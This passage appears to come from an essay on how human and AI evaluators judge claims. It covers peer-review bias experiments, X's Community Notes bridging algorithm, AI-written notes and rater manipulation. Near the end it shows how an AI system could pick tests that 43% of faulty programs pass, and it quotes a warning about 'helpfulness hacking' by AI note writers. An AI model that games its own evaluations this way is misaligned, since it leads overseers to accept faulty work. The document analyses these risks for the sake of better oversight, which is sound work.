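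Discussion among human reviewers can create similar agreement. Arbuzov and colleagues found that the correlation between two reviews of the same ICLR paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during the 2025 review process. If reviewers were converging on the paper's real quality, separate committees should converge too. At NeurIPS in 2021, however, the correlation between two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 before discussion to 0.586 after it. These results come from different conferences, but they suggest that a committee may be unanimous because its members influenced one another.

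Reviewers' influence on one another can favour either acceptance or rejection. At ICLR in 2025, reviewers raised 30% of ratings after the first round and lowered only 1.5%. When one reviewer had rated a paper much lower than the others had, that reviewer raised the rating about half the time. The conference accepted 53% of the papers whose lone critic raised the rating and 19% of the rest. It's unclear from these figures whether the higher rating caused the acceptance, since a good reply from the authors might have persuaded both the critic and the person deciding.

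Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, found the opposite tendency in two experiments with 369 evaluators of grant proposals. They controlled whether each evaluator saw scores above or below their own. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Those who saw lower scores also focused more on finding weaknesses.

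A likely reason for the difference is that ICLR authors could answer criticism and revise their papers, while the grant evaluators saw only other people's scores. If so, evaluators judging an AI system's claim should probably let the system answer objections before they compare scores. Otherwise one sceptic's low score could lead the others to lower theirs. But a persuasive system could also talk a critic out of a valid objection.

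### Identical methods, different results

To detect prior-driven bias, an experimenter has to keep the study the same and change only its result. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, did this with 75 referees from a journal of behaviourist psychology. He sent them a report of an invented experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity reduces their later interest in it. Most behaviourists denied that it does.

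One group of referees read results that supported the behaviourist view. Another group read the same results with two labels swapped, so that they contradicted it. A third group saw the method but no results. The ratings in the table run from 0 to 6:

| | Results supported behaviourism | Results contradicted it | No results shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the method | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
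| Average recommendation | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| Referees who noticed an error | 25% | 71% | 36% |

The method section accidentally said that the experimenters had divided eight children into groups of three. Only 3 of the 12 referees who liked the results pointed out the error, compared with 10 of the 14 who disliked them. These are small samples, but the difference is large. If three referees worked independently at these rates, all three would miss the error 42% of the time when they liked the results and 2% of the time when they disliked them.

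The referees who disliked the results checked the work better, so their scepticism had some value. A sound evaluator may also suspect a hidden fault in a study that reports something improbable, just as a surprising assertion can reduce trust in its source. Jonathan Koehler's *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (1993) develops this defence with a Bayesian analysis, which suggests that it may be defensible to rate studies more highly when their results agree with one's beliefs. Koehler also asked science graduate students, and then parapsychologists and their sceptics, to judge invented studies. In both experiments, people gave higher ratings to studies that agreed with what they already believed. The effect was stronger for general judgments of quality than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate.

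Even if each referee's doubts are reasonable, an editor can count them twice. Suppose an editor gives a claim a prior of 0.1, and a study supports it with a likelihood ratio of 9, after allowing for possible hidden faults. The editor's posterior should be 0.5. Now suppose a referee with the same prior gives the method a low score only because the result seems unlikely. If the editor treats this score as evidence about the method and cuts the likelihood ratio to 3, the posterior falls to 0.25 because the editor has counted the claim's low prior twice.

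Unlike Koehler, Mahoney tested only one camp, the referees of a behaviourist journal, so his results can't show whether referees from the opposing camp would have favoured the other version. They might have, or they might, for reasons unrelated to their theory, have disliked a study that found rewards harmful.

Evidence from outside peer review also suggests that prior beliefs bias people's judgments. In *Evaluating Scientific Research in the Context of Prior Belief*, Masnick and Zimmerman had 94 people predict a study's outcome before reading about it. Those whose predictions came true rated the study's method higher.

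In 2010, Emerson and colleagues reported a larger experiment with medical reviewers, which the European Association of Science Editors summarises in *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010). They sent reviewers for two orthopaedic journals one of two versions of a fabricated clinical trial, and 210 returned reviews. One version reported a positive finding and the other reported no difference. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other. They also scored the identical methods sections 8.24 in the positive version and 7.53 in the other, according to the abstract as quoted in Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*.

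In Emerson's trial, 97.3% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version and 80.0% recommended the other. A strict verdict rule can turn this moderate bias into a serious disadvantage. If three independent reviewers decided by majority, they would accept the positive version 99.8% of the time and the other version 90% of the time. If the journal required unanimity, the figures would be 92% and 51%.

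Reviewers may prefer positive findings whatever they believe about the hypothesis, so Emerson's result isn't necessarily prior-driven bias. *Nudging accurate scientific communication*, a 2023 paper, separates these explanations by asking participants which experiments they preferred and how strongly they believed the hypothesis. People with no opinion preferred positive results by 0.37 points on the study's scale. The statistical model implies that the strongest believers preferred positive results by 0.95 points and the strongest disbelievers preferred negative results by 0.21 points. Reviewers therefore seem to have both a general preference for positive results and a bias toward what they already believe. The general preference could count against an AI system's correct report of no effect even if nobody expected an effect.

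Evidence from ordinary publishing is weaker. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* compared real submissions and estimated that the odds of publication were 1.30 times as high for positive results. The 95% interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so the data are compatible with no bias or with a substantial one. Discover magazine, reporting on a later field experiment, noted that earlier studies of this kind had generally found larger effects. There is fairly good evidence that prior-driven bias exists, but nobody knows how often it changes a journal's decision.

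A famous experiment on peer review is weaker evidence of bias than its results suggest. In 1982, Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology articles to the journals that had printed them, replacing the authors' prestigious institutions with obscure invented ones. As *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) recounts, only three of 38 editors and reviewers noticed the resubmissions. The journals rejected eight of the nine articles that went through review, but they normally rejected about 80% of submissions. At that rate, chance alone would produce at least eight rejections out of nine 44% of the time. The experiment can't separate prejudice from noise because it had no comparison group of articles that kept their prestigious institutions.

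### Do reviewers punish novelty?

Part of the dispute over crowd reviewing was whether reviewers tend to disfavor revolutionary work. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues tested a similar question in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals at a research university, producing 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field.

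The finding about closeness is the stronger of the two. Evaluators at different distances from a proposal's subject reviewed the same proposal, so differences in proposal quality can't explain why those closer to the subject were harsher. Specialists may see more faults. Random assignment doesn't rule out quality as an explanation for the novelty finding, because highly novel proposals might also have been less likely to work.

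Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, using submissions to 49 journals. Papers in the most novel fifth were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be accepted than those in the least novel fifth. Editors favoured novel papers even when reviewers' recommendations were similar. This is good evidence against a general penalty on novelty, although authors choose what to submit and may hold back their riskiest work. The submissions were also finished research, whereas the grant evaluators had to guess whether a plan would succeed.

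Neither study directly measures how reviewers treat surprising truths. Teplitskiy and colleagues counted a paper as novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals, but such a paper can reach a conclusion that everyone expected. Another paper might cite only the standard literature and show that a central result in that literature is false. Reviewers could therefore favor new combinations of ideas and still resist surprising conclusions.

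### What became of rejected papers

Researchers usually judge whether reviewers were wrong to reject a paper by how often it was later cited. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping*, Siler, Lee and Bero (2015) followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. Of these, 808 were eventually published. The three journals had rejected the 14 most cited, 12 of them without sending them to reviewers.

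This is less damning than it sounds because leading medical journals reject most submissions of every kind. If the journals had accepted 8% of the published papers at random, they would have missed all of the top 14 about 31% of the time. Overall, they did better than chance. Papers that reviewers scored higher later received more citations, and papers that editors sent to reviewers before rejecting them did better than those they rejected immediately. But the journals don't seem to have been good at recognising the most influential work.

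Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern at NeurIPS. Among rejected papers, reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.22 with later citations on a logarithmic scale. Among accepted papers, the correlation was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not good ones.

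That conclusion needs some caution, because accepted papers had a narrower range of scores, which tends to weaken a correlation. But it fits the evidence that many rejections are deserved. Anyone who studied only the few famous papers that reviewers rejected would overlook the much larger number of weak papers they were right to reject.

### When authors say that AI did the work

An evaluator may also form a prior about a paper after learning that AI produced it. The available experiments test different parts of this possibility.

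In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) gave 297 people abstracts of computer science papers to edit. Some abstracts were the published originals, and GPT-4o had written the others. Three human reviewers then voted on each edited version. When editors didn't know the source, the reviewers accepted 73.0% of the abstracts that began as human text and 70.6% of those that began as AI text. When editors did know, the figures were 73.6% and 77.3%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

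Hazra and colleagues did not tell the reviewers which abstracts began as AI text, so the experiment tests reactions to AI-written prose, not to declared AI authorship. The reviewers also judged only how well an abstract presented research that had already passed peer review. They might have been much more suspicious if AI had produced the research itself.

Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027 and changed only the section in which authors state how they used AI. Six AI reviewers wrote 23,652 reviews of the different versions. All six gave lower average ratings when the statement credited AI with all the work than when it said the authors had used no AI, with drops ranging from 0.22 to 4.12 points on a ten-point scale. Three also penalised a statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments while the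 authors reviewed each step. None significantly penalised statements that AI had helped with writing, code or research.

Leysen and colleagues did not test human reviewers, and they know of no study that has tested whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating. Their result may also depend on wording. Among the declarations of AI use, only the one that credited AI with everything didn't say the authors took responsibility for the content, so the reviewers may have reacted partly because no one was accountable.

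The closest evidence about human reviewers comes from Sharma and colleagues, who studied real conference reviews and used word frequencies to detect AI writing in the papers. Human reviewers rated weak papers about one point lower when the text showed signs of AI, but rated strong papers about the same either way. The comparison is between different papers, so the weak ones with AI text may have had other faults.

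Signs of AI writing do seem to carry some information about a paper's quality. Sharma and colleagues found them in 6.2% of the papers that a separate human reviewer had placed in the lowest group and 2.2% of those in the highest. An editor who knows nothing else about a paper could reasonably use these signs. But a reviewer who has read the paper has already seen most of its faults, and lowering the score again because of the AI text could count them twice, as the radiologists did with the AI's predictions.

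Leysen and colleagues argue that reviewers who doubt AI should examine the work more closely, and that lowering its rating without doing so is bias. They are right when reviewers can inspect the code and data. Otherwise, reviewers' trust in whoever ran the experiments is part of the evidence. The same paper would deserve a lower rating if it came from an AI agent known to invent results, and might deserve a higher one if it came from an agent with a better record than human researchers.

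### From papers to AI claims

Conferences and journals ration space, so rejecting a paper doesn't mean calling it false. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2021, and its reviewers considered originality and importance as well as correctness. The senior reviewers also marked decisions they would have been willing to change. Excluding the disagreements that such changes would have removed lowers the disagreement rate from 23.0% to 16.0%. A panel that judges whether AI claims are true has no fixed number of places to fill, so it should avoid some of this noise. Rationing would return if an AI system produced more claims than people had time to check.

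Citation counts are a poor substitute for truth, because researchers may cite a false paper many times to refute it and ignore a correct one in an unfashionable field. The studies of rejected papers therefore show that reviewers miss influential work, which is weaker evidence than showing that they reject truths. The NeurIPS experiments don't measure truth at all. Evaluators of AI claims can better check whether they rejected truths in areas where someone eventually learns the answer, provided that the organisation also follows up the claims it rejected.

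Rejected papers also get more chances to be accepted than many AI outputs do. Cortes and Lawrence traced 427 of the 1,264 papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 to publication elsewhere, whereas a company may discard an AI system's answer after one vote.

The experiments on prior-driven bias probably carry over best, because they kept the evidence fixed and didn't rely on citations. A developer could run similar tests by giving different evaluators versions of an AI-written report that are identical except for their opposite results. If ratings of the method differed between versions, those ratings would partly reflect the evaluators' priors.

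Mahoney suggests asking referees to judge a study's relevance and method without seeing its results. In the experiment, referees who saw no results were about as favourable as those who saw results they liked. An AI system could likewise submit its plan for an investigation and reveal the answer only after evaluators had rated the plan. This wouldn't help with a bare assertion, which has no method to rate, or with a mathematical proof, where a reader can't judge the argument without seeing what it proves.

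Mahoney also warns that training referees to agree could leave them sharing the same prejudices. Two panels of behaviourists might have rejected the unwelcome version of the experiment every time and still scored perfectly on a test of consistency. The disagreement needed to reveal that kind of error would arise only if the second panel included people who expected the opposite result.

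## When approval must come from opposing camps

A bridging rule puts people with opposite expectations on the same panel and requires approval from both sides. The largest working example is Community Notes, which X uses to attach corrections to misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate each note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. The ratings determine whether X shows the note to everyone. Since September 2025, AI systems have also written notes, but only people rate them. X publishes the ratings, so researchers can study how people with opposed political views judge AI claims.

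### From supermajority to bridging

X originally showed a note if at least 84% of its raters found it helpful. Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe how contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side and reject notes from the other. A note could therefore pass with only one camp's support if that camp supplied most of the raters. In February 2022 X switched to a rule that gives more weight to agreement between people who have disagreed in the past.

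Requiring agreement across camps makes capture by one camp harder, but it doesn't help surprising truths get accepted. Suppose a rule requires a majority in each of two large camps, and everyone has the same evidence and an acceptance threshold of 0.5. The group then behaves like the median member of the more sceptical camp. If the camps' median priors are 0.5 and 0.1, a claim needs a likelihood ratio of 9 to pass, whereas an ordinary majority of both camps together would usually need less. Any claim that wins a majority in each camp also wins a majority overall, so the rule rejects every truth that majority voting rejects and may reject others. It also doesn't help when both camps doubt a true claim, even if they disagree about other things.

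Bertani and colleagues compared notes from the months before and after X switched to the new rule. Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule. The researchers asked ten independent evaluators to judge 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average, 28.8 versus 15.5, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Raters split less cleanly into two opposing groups after the switch, although their ratings of one another's notes became more negative. X was growing and changing in other ways at the time, so the new rule may not have caused these differences.

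### How X scores a note

X's algorithm codes the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and tries to predict the rating that each person u gives to each note n:

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here μ is an overall mean, i_u is the rater's leniency and i_n is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, so it is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm chooses all these numbers together to fit the predictions to the actual ratings as closely as possible, with a penalty for large values.

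The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without using labels for left or right. In practice, negative values mostly belong to left-leaning raters and positive values to right-leaning ones, according to *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026).

X shows a note if its helpfulness is at least 0.40, its viewpoint is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes some further checks. This can give a different result from counting votes. Suppose that the mean and leniency add up to 0.3 for every rater, and that two notes each have 90 Helpful ratings and 10 Not Helpful. The first note has 90% approval in each camp. Its helpfulness is about 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, before an adjustment for the number of ratings, and X shows it. The second note gets all its Helpful ratings from one camp and all its Not Helpful ratings from the other. The expected rating from someone halfway between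 the camps is 0.5, so the note's helpfulness is only about 0.2. If the camps' viewpoints are 0.7 and −0.7, the note's viewpoint is also about 0.7 or −0.7. The second note fails both tests, although it would have passed under the old rule.

The algorithm thus estimates how a rater in the middle would judge the note. This works only for disagreements the algorithm can represent. X gives each person a single viewpoint number "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of viewpoints in Community Notes. If doctors and patients disagree about a medical claim for reasons unrelated to politics, requiring support from left and right doesn't particularly protect either group from the other.

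### Why a note needs so many ratings

The penalty for large values makes the bar much higher for notes with few ratings. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that it is as if every note began with 8.97 extra ratings that showed no helpfulness at all. Take each real rating and subtract what the mean, the rater's leniency and the match of viewpoints would lead one to expect. If the average of these residuals is r̄ and the note has k ratings, its helpfulness is

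$$i_n = \bar r \times \frac{k}{k+8.97}$$

To reach 0.40, the note therefore needs

$$\bar r \ge 0.40\left(1+\frac{8.97}{k}\right)$$

The last column of this table assumes, as before, that mean and leniency add up to 0.3. It also assumes that the effects of viewpoint cancel out across raters and that nobody chooses Somewhat Helpful.

| Ratings | Mean residual needed | Share of Helpful ratings needed |
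|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | impossible |
| 12 | 0.70 | 100% |
| 22 | 0.56 | 86% |
| 51 | 0.47 | 77% |
| 200 | 0.42 | 72% |

The real minimum is close to this. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work at X, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a note effectively needs about ten ratings before X will show it.

Some such adjustment makes sense, because three favourable ratings might come from three friends. The extra ratings act as a low prior built into the rule, which evidence has to overcome. But they don't work quite like a sound evaluator's prior, because a favourable rating can lower a note's score.

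Suppose a note has 22 ratings with a mean residual of 0.565. Its helpfulness is 0.401, just enough to pass. Then a lenient rater who shares the note's viewpoint rates it Helpful. Before accounting for the note's helpfulness, the algorithm predicted 0.8 from this rater, so the residual is only 0.2. With everything else fixed, the note's helpfulness falls to 0.395 and X no longer shows it. The algorithm predicts that a helpful note will get 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2 from this rater, but the scale stops at 1, so even the highest possible rating falls short of the prediction. A sound evaluator would treat a Helpful rating from an easily pleased person as weak evidence for the note, but never as evidence against it.

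A note with heavy support can also score lower on helpfulness when more approval comes from one side, because the algorithm may attribute that approval to shared viewpoint instead of helpfulness. Bridging rules are meant to do this, but it means that a note's supporters can't always help it by rating it.

Most notes never meet the threshold for approval. Of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, X showed 91,670, or 10.7%. An earlier count, covering January 2021 to January 2025, put the share at 8.3%. X rejects few of the others and leaves most in a category called Needs More Ratings, where the public doesn't see them.

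Laprevotte looked at 529,847 notes in that category that had passed the main checks except the one on helpfulness. About a third would have passed with more ratings like the ones they already had. Among those at least six months old, 44% had received no ratings from qualified raters after the first day. For these notes, "needs more ratings" was in effect a rejection that had more to do with a shortage of attention than with disagreement between the camps.

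### How people rate notes written by AI

Li and Bakker ran their own AI note writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. One model searched for evidence, and another decided whether a post needed a note and, if so, wrote one. X labelled the notes as AI-written. The system produced 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and the researchers compared them with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings.

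On average, left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all gave AI notes a higher share of Helpful ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning raters, a difference that could be due to chance. Raters said more often that AI notes cited good sources, and less often that they were argumentative or biased.

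Despite these ratings, X showed only 13.1% of the AI notes, compared with 18.0% of the human ones. Timing is a likely reason, because AI writers could respond to a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write at any time. On posts with both kinds of note, people had written 66% of their notes before the AI wrote its own. Later notes get less exposure, and the AI notes had a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes. Under Laprevotte's formula, a note with 22 ratings needs a mean residual about 0.09 higher than a note with 51. That difference would cancel most of the AI's advantage among neutral raters.

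For a fairer comparison, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes then had a mean helpfulness of 0.21 and human notes 0.18. A slightly higher share of AI notes would have qualified, but that difference could be due to chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, 71.0% of comparisons were ties, 15.8% favoured the AI note and 13.2% favoured the human note. AI notes were probably a little better liked, but by much less than the headline comparison suggests.

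Two studies of the whole platform found that X showed AI notes more often than human ones. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), written for the R Street Institute, a US policy organisation, compared 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts with 392,451 by people. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for notes written between February and early May 2026.

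| Study | AI notes shown | Human notes shown | Notes compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | 13.1% | 18.0% | One AI writer and people, on the same posts |
| Purnell | 18.0% | 8.9% | Whole platform, September 2025 to March 2026 |
| De and colleagues | 14.1% | 9.0% | Whole platform, February to May 2026 |

These results seem to contradict each other mostly because the human figures differ. People were twice as successful on the posts in Li and Bakker's study as on the platform as a whole. Users had flagged those posts and an AI system had judged them worth correcting, so they were more likely to attract raters and to need a note. Elsewhere, people also write notes on posts that hardly anybody sees.

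X's rules also favour AI writers in the platform-wide comparison. Miller and colleagues explain that an AI account must pass quality checks before people rate its notes, and that its daily quota then depends on its record, which X scores as the share of notes it shows minus the share it rejects. An account scoring 10% may submit 50 notes a day, and one scoring 20% may submit 500. Poor AI writers therefore contribute few notes to the average, and no limit on poor human writers is as strict. The AI figure is also lower in Li and Bakker's study because they tested only their own system. The busiest AI account in Purnell's data had 23.5% of its notes shown.

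The platform-wide figures are therefore weak evidence that an AI would do better than a person on the same post, but good evidence that carefully selected AI notes can pass a bridging rule in large numbers. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to the publication Indicator. In June, X's AI writer alone produced 52% of the notes X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings.

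X's AI note writer reduces the number of ratings it needs by predicting what people will approve. Several models discard drafts that seem unlikely to succeed, and another deletes submitted notes with poor early ratings, sometimes after only three. This saves volunteers a lot of time, but the system can also reject a surprising but true note because it predicts that raters would, before most of them have seen it. Such a note won't appear in any count of notes that people voted down.

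X has also tried having AI draft a note, volunteers suggest changes and the AI revise it. De and colleagues found that the final versions scored better than the first drafts, yet X showed only 1.8% of these notes. The notes received few ratings, with a median of 5, and people who rated one version often didn't return to rate the next. In about 5% of suggestions, volunteers objected to using AI in Community Notes at all. The researchers think this reluctance may be one reason for the shortage of ratings, but they didn't test this.

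### Helpful notes and true notes

Raters on X don't have to say whether a note is true. A note can be accurate and still unhelpful, and AI writers often seem to produce notes of this kind. In Purnell's data, 50.6% of Not Helpful ratings on AI notes included the reason that the post didn't need a note, compared with 42.4% on human notes. Raters called AI and human notes incorrect about equally often, in 32% of Not Helpful ratings. Purnell describes AI notes that correctly identified the source of an entertainment clip or the origin of a character in a meme, but missed that the post was a joke. Rejecting such a note doesn't count as a false rejection here, because the raters may have believed it was accurate.

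The opposite mistake, approving a false claim, is more worrying. Li, De and colleagues (2025), a group that included X staff, argued in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* for letting AI write notes while only people rate them. They warned of "helpfulness hacking", in which AI systems learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are inaccurate. Requiring support from both camps gives some protection if each side is good at spotting the other's falsehoods, but little against a false claim that neither side has a reason to doubt.

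The evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines in which 97% were entirely accurate. This suggests that few false notes are accepted on a subject with plenty of authoritative sources. But the study can't be used to estimate how many accurate notes X failed to show. Neither can the studies of AI writers, because they measure approval and don't check a representative sample of unpublished notes for accuracy.

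### Good notes that honest raters fail to publish

Nobody knows for certain which notes in real data deserved to appear. For *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated notes and raters whose true characteristics they knew. They ran X's actual algorithm on the simulated ratings and checked which notes it would publish.

In simulations where 2,000 honest raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, the algorithm suppressed only 1.3% of the helpful ones. A second set of simulations had 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters, again all honest, with ratings spread as thinly and unevenly as they are on X. In most of these, the algorithm suppressed more than 40% of helpful notes. The figure was between 30% and 40% in the mildest case and above 80% when raters differed greatly in leniency. The two sets of simulations differed in other ways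 too, but the contrast suggests that thin ratings cause much of the problem, as Laprevotte's formula predicts.

Many of these errors may matter little. In the simulations, a note whose true helpfulness is 0.41 counts as wrongly suppressed if the algorithm estimates it at 0.39. In the mildest case, the published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the ones that should have been published. But the unpublished notes were about 53% more helpful than the ones that should have been left out, so the algorithm was suppressing some clearly good notes.

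The simulations also assume that X's model correctly describes each person with one number for viewpoint and one for leniency. Truong and colleagues reasonably present this as an easy test, since the algorithm should do best when its assumptions hold. But the exact percentages depend on how much the simulated raters vary, and several combinations of settings fit the real ratings about equally well. The 40% figure therefore suggests that the problem is large, but it is less reliable as an estimate of the problem's size on X.

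The researchers then added hostile raters who marked helpful notes as unhelpful. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, the algorithm published no helpful notes. X tries to exclude raters who often disagree with its final verdicts, and in the simulations this filter excluded hostile raters when there were only a few. Once there were enough of them to change the verdicts, their ratings matched those verdicts and the filter stopped excluding them.

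Hostile raters could also target notes with one political viewpoint. Suppressing 90% of the targeted notes took between 5% and 19% of all raters, depending on how polarised the other raters were and which notes they chose to rate. Notes with the opposite viewpoint were largely unaffected.

Recruiting 5% of all raters would be hard, because X had roughly 1.3 million contributors in late 2025. Attacking one note takes far fewer people. Laprevotte simulated attacks on real published notes and found that 24% of them could be taken down with a single hostile rating from an established account, and 66% with five. These attacks work because many notes only just pass.

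### Does strictness buy trust?

Defenders of the rule can accept that it hides many good notes and still support it. If X showed every note that one large camp liked, people in the other camp might stop believing any of them. A high threshold could then be sensible, because a false acceptance would damage trust in many later notes, while a false rejection would leave one misleading post uncorrected.

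De la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld (2025) take this defence seriously in *The trust-consensus paradox*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. They found support for Community Notes across the political spectrum, even among some users whose own posts had received corrections. They suggest that confidence might fall if X showed notes more often on divisive subjects.

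But their evidence doesn't show that strictness creates the trust. They also report research showing that people trust notes more than simple warning labels mainly because notes explain what is wrong. A note published under a looser rule would also explain what is wrong. A better test would show some users notes from a looser rule and compare their trust with that of other users.

The defence is stronger for partisan notes. Purnell describes a filter that holds back notes supported mostly by one side, even when most of their ratings are favourable. Without a filter like this, a camp with enough raters could publish attacks on its opponents, as it could before 2022.

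Support from only one side can't distinguish partisan falsehoods from truths that the other side dislikes. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 notes on the 2024 US elections that had received the most ratings. Their analysts judged 11 to be accurate, necessary and consistent with X's standards, but X had published only two of them. The posts left without a published note included false claims that the 2020 election had been stolen. The sample is small, and one organisation's analysts decided which notes were needed. These were also the most contested notes, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary ones, but it does show the rule failing where a correction might matter most.

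A shortage of ratings can't explain this failure, because these notes had more ratings than any others on the subject. More raters would help notes that both camps like and few people have seen, but not a true note that one camp firmly rejects. For such a note, X has to choose between showing a correction that many people will consider partisan and leaving a falsehood uncorrected.

A strict rule also doesn't stop organised groups from removing notes. De la Fuente and colleagues found no strong evidence of effective foreign manipulation, but they describe an influencer who claimed that Hurricane Milton was manufactured and asked more than 100,000 followers to vote against a note on the posts. Unfavourable ratings surged within an hour, and the note disappeared. Requiring approval from both camps makes false notes hard to publish, but it also lets either camp block a true one.

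### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes loosening the rule while still requiring support from both sides. X would compare a new note's ratings with those of notes it had already published, instead of calculating a score. If X once published a note on weaker evidence, it should publish this one too.

The comparison uses eight measures, four for each camp: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people with strong views. A new note passes if it matches or beats five earlier published notes on all eight measures. It fails if any rejected note matched or beat it on all eight. It also needs a minimum amount of support, and must still pass with one extra, imaginary rating that opposes it as strongly as possible.

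The rule adds up support instead of averaging it, so the 8.97 extra ratings disappear. If the precedents and the raters' characteristics stay fixed, another favourable rating cannot make an approved note fail.

Laprevotte tested the rule on the 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. It approved 69,074 of the 91,670 notes that X had published and another 35,945 that X had not. If X published any note that passed either its current rule or the new one, it would show 39% more notes. For notes that both rules approved, the new rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours.

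To judge the added notes, Laprevotte used ratings from people whom X had asked to rate notes at random, who are less likely to have sought out a note because they felt strongly about it. Leaving out the middle rating, 85.8% of their ratings for the added notes were Helpful, close to the 86.5% for notes that only X's rule approved and somewhat below the 90.8% for everything X published.

This is good evidence that X could show many more notes that people find helpful, but weaker evidence that it could do so without losing trust. About a third of the additions were notes that X's main model had firmly rejected, and these may include many that someone who favors strict approval would want to keep hidden. About 34% of the additions approved early would have failed on later evidence. Rechecking the additions until X's verdicts became final would leave 22,351 of them, and 91.0% of their random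 ratings were Helpful. The test replayed past ratings, so it doesn't account for how publishing a note earlier might have changed its later ratings.

The proposal would make it harder to suppress notes but easier to promote them. In Laprevotte's simulations, one hostile established account could take down 5.6% of published notes if X used both rules, compared with 24.4% under X's main rule alone. But five cooperating accounts could get 17.7% of pending notes published, compared with 4.0% under the main rule alone. Requiring each note to pass even without its most valuable supporting rating would cut that 17.7% to 11.9%, but would also eliminate almost half the additional notes.

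## How a manipulator wins over a quota

The accounts that promoted or suppressed notes on X used their own ratings to do it. A manipulator can instead leave the voting to honest evaluators and control what they see. If the manipulator asserts a claim regardless of whether it is true, a sound evaluator who suspects this gives the assertion little weight. A more dangerous manipulator tells the truth often enough that evaluators have good reason to keep listening.

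### Persuading one evaluator

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) imagine a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant, guilty or not. The prosecutor and the judge both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report all the results honestly.

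Without an investigation the judge always acquits, and with one that reveals the whole truth the judge convicts 30% of the time. The prosecutor can do better with a test that incriminates every guilty defendant and a share q of the innocent ones. After an incriminating result, the odds of guilt are 0.3 / 0.7q. The judge convicts if these odds are at least 1, so the prosecutor can raise q as far as

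$$q = \frac{0.3}{0.7} = \frac{3}{7} \approx 0.43$$

and the judge then convicts with probability

$$0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7} = 0.60$$

Out of 1,000 defendants, the judge convicts all 300 guilty ones and 300 of the 700 innocent ones. The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to produce convictions, and still reasons correctly, because an incriminating result does make guilt 50% likely. But the investigation doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. The judge gets 700 of them right, the same number as by acquitting everyone without looking at the evidence.

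An AI system that chooses how to test its own work is in the prosecutor's position. It could pick software tests that all correct programs and 43% of faulty ones pass, then report the results accurately, so an evaluator who looked only for false statements would find none.

For other priors and acceptance thresholds, the largest share of false claims that a manipulator can get one sound evaluator to accept is

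$$\theta = \frac{\text{prior}}{1-\text{prior}} \times \frac{1-t}{t}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang (2024), in *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion*, call θ the evaluator's persuasion level, a term they take from Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*. With a prior of 0.3, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cuts θ from 43% to 14%.

In this model, a higher threshold doesn't cause more true claims to be rejected. The manipulator wants true claims accepted too, so it responds to a stricter evaluator with a more discriminating test. But when the quality of the evidence is fixed, as in the airliner example, a higher threshold causes more rejections of true claims. Strictness therefore helps an evaluator when the persuader could provide better evidence and was holding it back.

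### Telling evaluators different things

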